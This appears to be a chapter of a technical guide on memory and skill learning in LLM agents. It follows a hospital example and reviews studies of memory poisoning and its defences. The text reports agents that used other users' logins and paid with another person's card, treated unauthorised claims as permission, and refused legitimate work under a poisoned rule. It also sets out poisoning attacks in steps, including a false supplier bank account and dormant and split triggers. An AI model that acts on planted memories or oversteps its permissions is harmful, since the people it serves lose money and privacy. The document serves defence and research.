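If the trial goes badly, the hospital needs to be able to restore the previous rules. GRASP makes this easier by recording which kind of failure prompted each skill, how the skill scored on the probe and which earlier skill it replaced. The hospital should also keep runs from the trial out of M until the rule has passed, because a withdrawn rule might return through the runs it shaped.

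## Limiting where a lesson applies and what it may change

Most of the harmful lessons described so far were correct for some task or period, and caused harm when the agent applied them outside it. "Always filter by date" works for monthly admissions, and the note saying that day-surgery patients were in the admissions table was true until July. People ask for narrow scope to prevent this kind of misuse, but the phrase covers four separate limits.

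| Limit | Example of a lesson without it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When the lesson applies | "Always filter by date" | The agent misses the penicillin reaction from 2017 |
| Which part of the agent it may alter | The agent changes its query tool to add the current year to every search | Allergy searches fail, and the analyst finds no bad rule in S |
| Who shares it | One manager's meaning of "last year" enters everybody's memory | A doctor gets a count for the wrong twelve months |
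| What authority it carries | A supplier's suggestion to reorder gloves becomes a standing instruction | The agent places an order that nobody approved |

A lesson with a precise trigger can still be too broad. "If a question mentions last year, count back twelve months," for example, suits only some users. Ding and colleagues also distinguish an item's scope (the users, tasks, tools and times it is for) from its authority to influence an action. One of their examples is a saved login that still works long after the user meant it to expire.

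Limiting what a lesson may change makes mistakes easier for people to find. The analyst can read a sentence in S and delete it, while a changed tool affects every run without appearing in the prompt. Faults inside tools were also the hardest for Das and colleagues' monitor to catch.

### Rewriting the rule about dates

The hospital could replace "Always filter by date" with this entry:

| Field | Content |
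|---|---|
| Trigger | The question asks for a count and names a period |
| Instruction | Filter by the date of the event before counting |
| Exception | For one patient's allergies or drug reactions, search the whole record and report the dates |
| May alter | The query for the current question only |
| Users | All hospital staff |
| Authority | Advice on writing queries, with no permission to change records |
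| Owner | The records analyst |
| Expiry | 4 November 2026, unless the owner renews it |

The lesson needs the exception even though its trigger is fairly narrow. If a doctor asks how many drug reactions a patient has had this year, the trigger applies, and without the exception the agent would answer only "none". The exception makes it also report the reaction from 2017.

An expiry date limits how long a wrong rule can last, but doesn't stop a rule from becoming wrong. If the day-surgery note from May had expired after three months, the analyst would have checked it in August, some weeks after the hospital moved the records. Shorter periods mean more work. With 200 rules, each renewed twice a year, the analyst has about eight to check every week. Notes about the hospital's own tables should probably expire sooner than general advice about dates.

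Some of GRASP's skills also include conditions for when not to use them. Moll and colleagues print one for a household agent about cleaning an object before putting it away. One of its triggers is that the agent has picked up something it hasn't cleaned, which on its own would cover almost any task. The skill also includes a warning not to use it when the task doesn't mention cleaning, because doing so would waste steps.

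### Using skills on a different test

Moll and colleagues tested how well skills transfer by freezing the libraries that gpt-oss-120b had learned on one benchmark and using them on others. FHIR-AgentBench, like MedAgentBench, consists of questions about patient records. DBBench, which uses ordinary databases, served as a non-clinical control. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Skills learned on | MedAgentBench | MedAgentBench-v2 | FHIR-AgentBench |
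|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6 | 61.1 | 51.5 |
| MedAgentBench | 88.8 | 78.1 | 47.2 |
| MedAgentBench-v2 | 51.6 | 76.9 | 45.7 |
| FHIR-AgentBench | 45.3 | 67.2 | 58.2 |
| DBBench | 38.5 | 57.8 | 48.3 |

The two versions of MedAgentBench share a convention for calling tools. Skills from the first version worked about as well on the second as the second's own skills. Skills from the second version helped much less on the first, adding 11 points, compared with 48 for the first version's own skills.

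On FHIR-AgentBench, every skill library borrowed from another benchmark lowered the score. This test has the agent call Python tools and answer in free text, and Moll and colleagues say that skills written for the other convention made the agent produce malformed calls. That probably explains only part of the drop, because scores rose by five or six points when skills from FHIR-AgentBench were used under the other convention. The DBBench skills contain nothing clinical, yet they lowered the score almost as much as those from MedAgentBench, so irrelevant instructions may do harm whatever convention they follow. The losses are also roughly as large as the variation between repeated trials.

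A shared subject is therefore a poor reason to expect a skill to transfer from one task to another. One skill from MedAgentBench-v2 checks that every patient on opioids also has a prescription for naloxone, which reverses an overdose. It identifies the drugs by codes specific to the test's server. An agent using the skill in a real hospital might search for the wrong codes and conclude that no patients were taking opioids. Moll and colleagues warn against treating such skills as clinical rules.

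### Giving one model's skills to another

Skills also transfer between models, but better in one direction than the other. On new kinds of task in MedAgentBench, gpt-oss-120b scored 77.8% with GPT-5.4's skills, compared with 56.3% with its own. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved more, from 41.7% to 71.1%. On familiar kinds of task, GPT-5.4's skills helped Gemini slightly but lowered gpt-oss's score by 12.8 points.

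GPT-5.4 did worse with gpt-oss's skills than with its own, scoring 72.4% instead of 85.4% on familiar tasks and 51.7% instead of 80.6% on new ones. But without any skills it scored only 45.1% and 1.7%, so the weaker model's skills still helped a lot. A hospital that upgrades its model could keep the old rules at first and let the new model revise them.

Moll and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can describe facts about the environment that a weaker one can follow but not work out. This doesn't hold for every kind of memory. In the Continual-ARC experiments, Qwen gained almost nothing from GLM's notes until it also received guidance on using them. When GPT-5.4 wrote libraries with five rival methods, the weaker models scored at most 35% on new tasks, though those libraries had not helped GPT-5.4 much either. The new tasks were also of only two kinds, which limits the evidence for transfer.

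### Which tasks suit this kind of learning

GRASP's results outside medicine varied widely.

| Environment | Test tasks | No skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 20 | 23.3% | 51.7% | +28.4 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 50 | 20.7% | 41.3% | +20.6 |
| DBBench (database queries) | 60 | 65.6% | 70.6% | +5.0 |
| Operating-system tasks | 35 | 48.6% | 49.5% | +0.9 |

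Moll and colleagues think the method works best where similar tasks recur and a program can check the result. Household tasks, shopping tasks and some types of database query fit that description. On the operating-system tasks, the agent can take almost any action, and a mistake on one task may have little in common with a mistake on the next.

The two environments with large gains also started lowest, so they had the most room to improve. This can't fully explain the gains, because the operating-system tasks had more room to improve than DBBench and gained less. However, the tests were small and used only one model, and the gain on ALFWorld is fewer than six tasks.

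Skills also can't remove a limit set outside the agent. On MedAgentBench-v2, GPT-5.4 often used up its eight permitted actions paging through search results, and none of the six learning methods clearly reduced these failures.

At the hospital, monthly counts are a good subject for learned rules because staff ask for them constantly and the analyst can check the answers. But if a manager asks why readmissions have risen, the agent might approach the question differently each time, and nobody can quickly tell whether its explanation is right. A rule drawn from one such run would rest on a single case that may have been judged wrongly.

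### When one user's lesson reaches another

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that share one memory among several users. They tested EHRAgent, run with GPT-4o, on two databases of patient records, and an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace. They wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user but wrong for others. In one case, a user asks for last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores the exchange, and when another user asks about "last year" and means the calendar year, it counts the wrong months.

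The stored conventions changed later users' results in 60% and 71% of runs on the two databases, and in 57% on Slack. These rates show how readily an agent applies one person's convention to another person, but they do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the team chose the conventions to cause errors and paired them with related questions. On one database, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that a user could easily have believed, and in the rest the agent gave no answer.

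As a remedy, a model rewrote each record before storage to remove personal conventions. This cut the rate to 6% on Slack, but only to 41% and 33% on the databases. The model had edited the descriptions but not the stored code, so the agent could still copy a query that counted back twelve months.

Shared memory can also contain passwords. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) pooled 763 logins from 99 simulated users of everyday apps. With the main settings, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required, but the agents hardly ever used one. Even when notes were worded as facts about the current user, DeepSeek used another user's login in only 3 of 60 runs.

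The models behaved very differently when the user's own login was replaced with somebody else's and presented as a record from the user's earlier sessions. Seven models used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. In another variant, the record was tagged with the real owner's name, but the agent ignored the tag and bought earbuds with that person's saved card. The run passed all nine of the task's checks because they tested whether the earbuds had been bought, not whose account paid for them.

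Naming the owner within the note itself worked much better, reducing login misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305. A name tagged on at the end of the line was less reliable: Grok 4.7 never misused a login with such a tag, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 35 runs. If a note names the wrong owner, much of the misuse returns. When memory contained only correct logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with names in the notes. Because only separate stores for each user kept other people's logins out of the prompt, So and colleagues see naming as a second layer behind access control.

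*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a privacy test for systems with several users, supports that order of priorities. It covers leaks through agents' outputs, their messages to each other and their shared memory. Better system design helped, but even the best models did not reliably restrict information to the people entitled to it.

### Advice and permission

A stored sentence can gain authority because the memory no longer records its source. "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user, who can approve a change of address, or from a third party, who can't. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of histories that differ only in who supplied the information. They had seven models condense the histories into memories, using seven sets of instructions.

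In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories implied more authority than their source allowed. The other combination had no such memories only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims. The average rate was 17.8% overall and ranged by model from about 5% for GPT-5.5 to 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When agents received memories that no longer showed their source, they took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time.

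The team then had a model identify each memory's main source and stored a label with the memory. The label shows whether the user authorised the content, a trusted source only stated it, or nobody endorsed it. A calendar can establish that Tuesday at three is free, but not that the user wants to book it. From writing the memory to acting on it, labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to none, while the task success rate stayed at about 40%. That rate is low partly because a task failed whenever the memory omitted a fact the task needed. A system that remembers more might therefore also give the labels more chances to fail.

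The hospital can add a limit that doesn't depend on labels or the model. If the agent's database login is read-only, no rule in S can make it change a patient's record. When the agent needs to place orders, the ordering system can require a person's approval each time, whatever the agent remembers about earlier orders.

### How current products separate memory

Anthropic's platform keeps memory in stores, which appear to the agent as directories of files. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can attach up to eight stores to a session and make each one read-only or writable. The file system enforces this, so the agent can't write to a read-only store even if its prompt contains an instruction to do so. Stores are writable by default, so if a developer forgets to change the setting on a shared store, every session that uses it can write to it.

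The documentation suggests one store for each user, team or project, with shared reference material in a separate read-only store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives a similar example, with one store that the whole organisation can read and a store for each user that the agent can read and write. At the hospital, approved rules could go in the shared store and new lessons in the personal ones. A lesson would reach everyone only after it passed the acceptance gate and the analyst copied it to the shared store.

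A log shows which agent and session made each change. Anthropic keeps old versions for at least 30 days and recent versions of current files for longer. Developers can erase sensitive text from an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. To be sure of having May's rules in September, the hospital should export them.

Other products set similar limits. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a simpler feature for which developers manage the storage, and it tells them to confine the agent to a single directory. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, keeps each conversation's saved state separate from stores that several conversations can use, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory*. Mem0, which sells memory software, says in *Preventing Context Leaks When Multiple Agents Share a User Thread* that its product ties memories to a particular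 user or conversation.

These controls determine who can read or change a lesson, but not when the agent applies it. If the hospital puts "Always filter by date" in the read-only store, every session receives it and no agent can correct it.

### What narrow lessons cost

An agent that keeps a separate memory for each user can repeat the same mistake with each of them. Suppose it serves 200 members of staff, and each memory needs one wrong answer before the agent learns to filter by date. Up to 200 people would then get a wrong answer, compared with one if they shared a memory, and the analyst would have to check and renew up to 200 versions of the same rule.

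*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a system meant to provide the benefit of sharing without the mix-ups. Its agents share procedures but keep each user's preferences private. A shared procedure lists which preferences matter, and the agent looks up their values in the current user's memory. The hospital's shared procedure might be "If a question includes 'last year', look up what this user means by it."

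ShareMem outperformed separate memories with all four models on website navigation, personal services and coding. On websites, the share of correct steps rose by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. That is close to a best case, because users were tested only on websites their own memories didn't cover. When those memories covered about half of the websites, the 4.1-point gain shrank to 1.3, and at nearly full coverage it disappeared. Sharing is therefore most useful to new staff and for rare questions.

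Sharing memory also makes the quality of each lesson more important. When Hu and colleagues replaced correct demonstrations with the agents' own imperfect runs, the score fell by 5.9 points with shared memory and by 1.5 points with separate memories. Sharing preferences as well as procedures lowered average scores on personal services and coding for all four models. The agents sometimes applied another user's preferences even though the notes were labelled and they were instructed not to.

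Whether a particular rule is worth sharing depends on how often it fits. Let p be the chance that it suits another user's question, g the benefit when it does and h the harm when it doesn't. Sharing helps on average if

p × g > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (g + h).

If an unnoticed wrong count does four times as much harm as a correct use of the rule does good, the rule has to fit more than 80% of the time to do more good than harm. The rewritten rule about dates would probably meet that threshold. A rule that "last year" means the past twelve months would not if most staff mean the calendar year.

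Narrow rules are also harder to retrieve. GRASP avoids this problem by giving the agent its whole library of at most ten skills, but that would not work with hundreds of rules for different wards. Hu and colleagues' system first looks for lessons from the same website and uses broader ones only to fill the remaining places. This worked better than ranking all lessons by similarity, but the test supplied the website's name. The hospital could use the asker's department in the same way, although staff may well ask about conditions outside their department's specialty, such as a surgical nurse asking about pneumonia.

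Merging similar lessons keeps their number down. In Hu and colleagues' coding test, a shared memory that could only grow reached 462 to 493 entries. The version that revised and merged its entries ended with 1 to 40 and scored higher on all three sets of tasks. But merging can remove the conditions that made each rule safe. If the hospital merges the surgical ward's rule about dates with the pharmacy's, the analyst should rerun both departments' test questions before either uses the merged rule.

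## Malicious input that enters memory, and the defences against it

The faulty lessons described so far came from honest mistakes. In memory poisoning, somebody deliberately gets false or malicious content stored so that it influences later runs. If the agent reads outside messages and takes notes on them, an attacker may be able to do this with just an email, without breaking into the hospital's computers.

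### Why poisoned memory outlasts an ordinary attack

In an ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page. It can work because a language model reads everything in its prompt as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between the user's instructions and other people's data. Without memory, the attack ends with the run. With memory, it could go like this:

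1. In May, the hospital agent reads an email that seems to come from a supplier of gloves and gives a new bank account.
2. The agent stores the account number as a fact about the supplier.
3. In July, somebody asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice. The agent retrieves the note and pays the attacker.
4. A model reads the July run, which looks like a success, and writes a rule for paying this supplier.

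Nothing in the July prompt looks like an attack, because the email is gone and only the agent's own note remains. After step 4, the false account number is also part of a rule supported by a successful run, and deleting the note will not remove that rule.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often one poisoned tool result affects an agent's later tasks. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and added the malicious text once, during the first task. The text caused the behaviour the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. After another model improved the wording over several rounds, the range was 30% to 71%.

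The poison also spread within memory. Even with the original wording, 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved any poison got at least some of it from entries that the memory system had written or rewritten since the attack. In one system, Letta, which always keeps a core memory in the prompt, the poison took hold in only 17% of sequences but influenced 15% of all later tasks, so where it took hold, it probably affected most later tasks.

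### How malicious content gets in

The earliest well-known attack, *AgentPoison* (2024), assumed that the attacker had direct access to an agent's memory or knowledge base. It planted malicious examples there, which went unused until a request contained a chosen trigger. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, consider this assumption of direct access unrealistic for most attackers, although a dishonest employee might have it.

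MINJA (2025) describes an attack that needs only ordinary queries. The attacker, a regular user of an agent whose memory several people share, asks a series of innocent-looking questions that lead the agent to write misleading records into that memory. In a hospital, such a record might make the agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data.

Attackers who are not users can reach an agent's memory through web pages, emails and tool results. In the Zombie Agents attack (2026), an agent that searches the web stores instructions from a malicious page, and its own memory updates then preserve them. Torres and colleagues object that the attack relies on the agent storing the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. Their own attack uses a single email or calendar invitation. They tested it in 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four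 models. The malicious content entered memory in about 98% of attempts, and the agents acted on it about 60% of the time.

An attacker can also fake a successful run. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of how memory systems withdraw old entries, describes MemoryGraft (2025) as an attack that plants false records of past work, which the agent later retrieves as precedents. The attack exploits experience-following, since an agent that copies its successes will also copy an invented one. The hospital can block the simplest version by letting only its logging software write to M, so that a document describing a successful run never counts as a run. This would not stop the glove fraud, because the July payment really took place.

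### MINJA with a memory that is not empty

MINJA reported that over 95% of its injections succeeded, as did over 70% of its attacks on most datasets. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that these rates depended on the memory being nearly empty. They retested the attack on a health-records agent, using 50 wordings, and then added six legitimate records to its memory before the attack. The table shows how often the agent gave the wrong patient's data.

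| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The agent retrieves the stored questions whose wording is closest to the new one. Once memory held correct records about the same patient, these often took the places that poisoned records would have filled. Llama still accepted nearly all the poison but followed the correct examples instead. Retrieving more records brought the poison back. (The attacker made four queries instead of two in the last two rows, but the extra queries had made little difference on their own.)

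Sunil and colleagues infer that a real hospital would be very hard to attack in this way because it has far more records. That seems too optimistic. The test used one pair of patients and two small, old models, and the two records about the patient in question probably protected the agent, rather than the size of its memory. A newly admitted patient has no such records, however many the hospital holds about other people.

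MemoryDojo supports the same conclusion. When the agent's memory already held about 48 harmless conversations, the poison influenced at most 5% of later tasks. But in four of the five memory systems, it still influenced at least one later task in 13% to 45% of sequences.

### Eager memory helps attackers

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on gpt-oss-120b. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's agent has to decide to search its memory. The team wrote 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack, from open commands to false facts and invented precedents.

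On average, HERMES stored the malicious content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. When the content was in memory, it influenced a later session 65% of the time in HERMES and 17% in OpenClaw. The combined rate at which content was stored and then influenced a later session is about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw, calculated by multiplying the two rates within each class of attack and averaging the results.

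Dash and colleagues conclude that the habits that make memory useful on long tasks also make it easier to poison. They did not measure usefulness, though Anthropic's database test gives some support for reading memory readily. The two agents differ in too many ways to show which habit contributes most to the danger. The retest of MINJA gives cleaner evidence about retrieval, because the attack's success rate rose as the agent retrieved more records.

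However, reading memory eagerly and writing to it eagerly are separate choices. The hospital's agent could load every approved rule at the start of each run and still store very little from outside messages.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to poison assistants' memories for advertising. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites and in emails. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and free tools for making the buttons were available online.

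These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many assistants stored the instruction or whether anyone received worse advice because of it. It says that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurs in its Copilot assistant. Dash and colleagues also cite reports by security researchers on Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock. The evidence shows that people outside research have a motive to plant instructions in assistants' memory and try to do so, but not how much harm they have done.

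### Three levels of attack

Defences can act before the system stores an entry, when the agent retrieves it, when the agent acts on it, or after somebody discovers the attack. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, show why the stage matters. They divide attacks into three levels:

- In a direct attack, one record is harmful on its own, such as a false bank account.
- In a split attack, several records each look harmless but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together.
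- In a dormant attack, a record has no effect until a certain situation arises, such as the preparation of the monthly accounts.

They tested ten models on 1,227 cases. The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Check each new record for consistency before storing it | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
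| Prefer reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filter out unusual records | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Consistency check, reliable sources and filter combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Have a model judge each record before storing it | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |

Gao and colleagues argue that checks before storage inherently miss split and dormant attacks, because such a check reads one record at a time and can't account for what the agent will later combine it with or when. The figures support a milder claim, that these checks work less well against such attacks. The consistency check removed about 90% of successful direct attacks and more than half of the split and dormant ones.

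Preferring reliable sources showed almost the opposite pattern, doing little against direct or dormant attacks but cutting split attacks by two-thirds, plausibly because a split attack fails if any of its pieces is missing. Combining the defences worked best at every level and lowered accuracy on clean tasks by less than a point. The combination still let through about one dormant attack in seven, and it was tested only on attacks prepared in advance, not on attackers who adapt to the defence.

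### Before storage

Scanning incoming text for suspicious instructions can miss an attack that politely states a false fact. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or repetition but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model, it caught 85% of their demanding messages and 6% of their polite ones.

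Newer models show a similar weakness when they decide what to remember. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) gave six current models documents with planted content. Five of them together saved 34 of 290 bluntly worded items, but 132 of 250 plainly worded ones. The sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, saved everything. A keyword filter had no effect, because the model stores its own note instead of the original text.

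If the wording doesn't give a lie away, its source might. Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry, which has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on usefulness (u), reliability (r), type (t) and origin (o). An instruction has t = 1, contact details have t = 0.1 and a plain fact has t = 0. The user has o = 1 and an untrusted email has o = 0.2. The system stores the memory if

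0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6.

An instruction from an untrusted email gets a risk score of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is too risky to store. A colleague's supposed new address from the same email scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the address looks essential, so that u = 1, the first test gives 0.6 even with no reliability, and the system stores it. Torres and colleagues use a false change of address like this to explain their attack. The formula gives commands a high risk score but false facts a low one, which may be why this level still admitted most of the poisoned entries.

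At the strictest level, a model answers seven questions, including whether the content could do harm, and a second model checks that nobody has manipulated the first. This cut the share of malicious content that was stored to about 15% with three of the models. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the long checklist poorly, 77% was still stored.

Asking a model for a single trust score can make a defence too strict or too lax. In a defence that Sunil and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidate memories, so the agent learned nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned, and gave them all the highest possible score. The team suggests checking the claims in a memory against a database that the attacker can't change. If a note says that a patient's records have moved, the hospital can check its patient index. If an email gives a new bank account for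 a supplier, somebody can call the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the email.

### At retrieval

A second check, at retrieval, can catch what the first one missed and can also take into account what the user has just asked. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen drops memories that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, make unverifiable outside claims, or contain instructions. With this screen and the strictest storage policy, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with three models and 20% with Llama.

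The defence made agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues scored agents' answers against reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For A-Mem, the memory system they report in most detail, the score usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the stricter settings, and the agent mostly still chose the right tools. The score fell further with Llama because it also blocked legitimate memories. The team built its own test around a simulated working week, and none of the attackers knew about the defence.

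Keeping data separate from instructions makes sense for emails, but an agent that learns also stores rules that are instructions, such as "If the question names a period, filter by date". A screen that dropped every instruction would delete most of S. AM-Sentry therefore keeps an instruction if its source is trusted, so the screen's reliability depends on the accuracy of its source labels.

Checking at both stages also helped in *HEAMS*, which tested its memory system, MilaMem, against 360 attacks from Dash and colleagues' benchmark. The malicious input influenced 60% of answers without screening and 11.4% when a model screened memories both before storage and at retrieval.

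Most of what such a screen examines is harmless, so its false alarms also matter. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on long conversations that contained no attack. A screen at retrieval withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 of these decisions found only two justified. The screen judged each memory without seeing the question or the conversation the memory came from.

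These mistakes had no detectable effect on accuracy. Each question came with ten memories, so losing one often made no difference. Losing one could matter more at the hospital, where a single rule may be all that stops the agent from missing a patient's allergy. The four defences together added only 4.5% to the number of tokens.

### At the moment of action

A defence at this stage limits what malicious input can do once it reaches the agent. Motwani tested one in a simulated office over 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model. Each item was a false payment account, contact or report recipient, or an instruction to send material to an outside address. In one condition, the agent saw a label showing whether each memory came from the user or from an outside document. In another, the software also enforced the labels by preventing an outside memory from triggering a payment or message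 until the user had seen the memory's value and source and confirmed it. The table shows how often planted items succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

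Labels alone were almost enough protection for four of the models. They did little for Llama, because it used an outside memory in nearly every case where it had no better one. The effectiveness of labels therefore depends on the model, and may change when a developer switches to another.

The remaining 5% of planted items that succeeded with Llama did so because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. The success rate rose to 15% when the user approved half of them and fell to zero when the user approved none. Real people might approve more than one in ten if the agent asks them often. They might also "confirm" a false account number by checking it against the email it came from.

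Motwani then removed the planted items to test how the defence affected performance when nobody was attacking. With enforcement, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without any defence. The simulated office relied on 15 legitimate facts from outside documents, and the agent needed one exchange with the user the first time it used each fact, so 15 of the 105 requests, or about 14%, involved the user. After that exchange, the software treated the fact as the user's own. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of new outside facts, not the number of requests, which should suit a hospital that pays the same suppliers every month.

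When the system showed labels without enforcing them, the careful models (Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku) completed fewer requests without asking the user, only 70% to 75%. When the system merged a user's answer with an older outside note on the same subject, it labelled the result untrusted, and the agent later asked the same question again. Merging trusted and untrusted entries separately solved this.

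As in most of these studies, the attacks did not adapt. But enforcement doesn't depend on an attack's wording, so it should work better than a detector against a cleverer attacker, at least until the request reaches a person.

### After somebody discovers the attack

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends quarantining a false note before deleting it. When the supplier complains that nobody has paid, the system would move the note where the agent can't retrieve it, and somebody would record what it is connected to. Deleting the note immediately could destroy the evidence needed to find the rule about paying the supplier.

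Restoring an old copy of the memory is simpler, but a copy from before the May email would also lack two months of good lessons. Rollback through lineage removes only the entries derived from the bad source. Motwani tried this at the end of each simulation by withdrawing every document that contained a planted item. Without source labels, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that the agent had stored remained, while none remained with labels.

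That result counts only the poison removed, and Motwani did not measure how many true memories were removed with it. Some probably were, because the labels applied to everything the agent learned from a session with an outside document. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that a rollback also covers only the descendants that somebody has found. If the agent wrote a new rule without recording what was in its prompt, a search through the links will not find that rule.

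### Would an acceptance gate catch a poisoned rule?

An acceptance gate can catch a poisoned rule whose harm shows up on ordinary requests. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, give an example from an attack on a defence system that learns security rules from the attacks it sees. A hidden instruction got the agent to add an outsider to a private channel, and the system learned a rule that treated adding people to channels as dangerous. The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite somebody before the attack, and 18 afterwards. The system still blocked all 60 attempts to repeat the original attack, so the new rule would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of attacks.

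Noor and Jiang then added a gate that tests each rule before the system stores it. A model writes eight legitimate requests of the same kind and checks whether the rule would block them. A separate check looks for rules that don't distinguish the user's own requests from outside ones. Of the 25 rules proposed in ten poisoned runs, 15 were already narrow enough. The system narrowed nine others, and one stayed too broad after two attempts. The gate substantially reduced the wrongful refusals but did not eliminate them.

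A dormant rule is harder to catch because it changes nothing until its trigger appears. A gate that only checks for losses, like the last one in Nakajima's Regimes, would let it through. GRASP also requires a gain, which a purely dormant rule can't provide, but an attacker can hide the trigger in a rule that helps. Noor and Jiang describe two such attacks. TBA steers an agent towards a skill with a hidden trigger while preserving its performance on clean tasks. SkillPoison starts from genuine successes and removes the conditions under which they were safe. Both kinds of skill could be useful enough to be admitted to the library.

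Random test questions can easily miss a rare trigger, so it is better to write tests from the rule itself. If a rule mentions the monthly accounts, the hospital can run the agent on those accounts with and without the rule. In MemPoison, Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that dormant records had much more influence when the trigger was present. But they already knew the triggers, whereas a hospital would have to recognise one in the rule's text.

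This approach fails against split attacks, where no single rule causes the harm. A memory of 200 rules contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, far too many to test. A gate on S also doesn't stop the agent from retrieving a poisoned run directly from M.

None of these studies tested a regression gate against dormant poison, so nobody knows how much would get through. The hospital should therefore not accept a rule of doubtful origin just because it scores well. If outside text contributed to a rule, the analyst should read the rule and check its claims independently before it enters the shared store. Even a rule that has passed every test should not be able to trigger a payment to an unconfirmed account.
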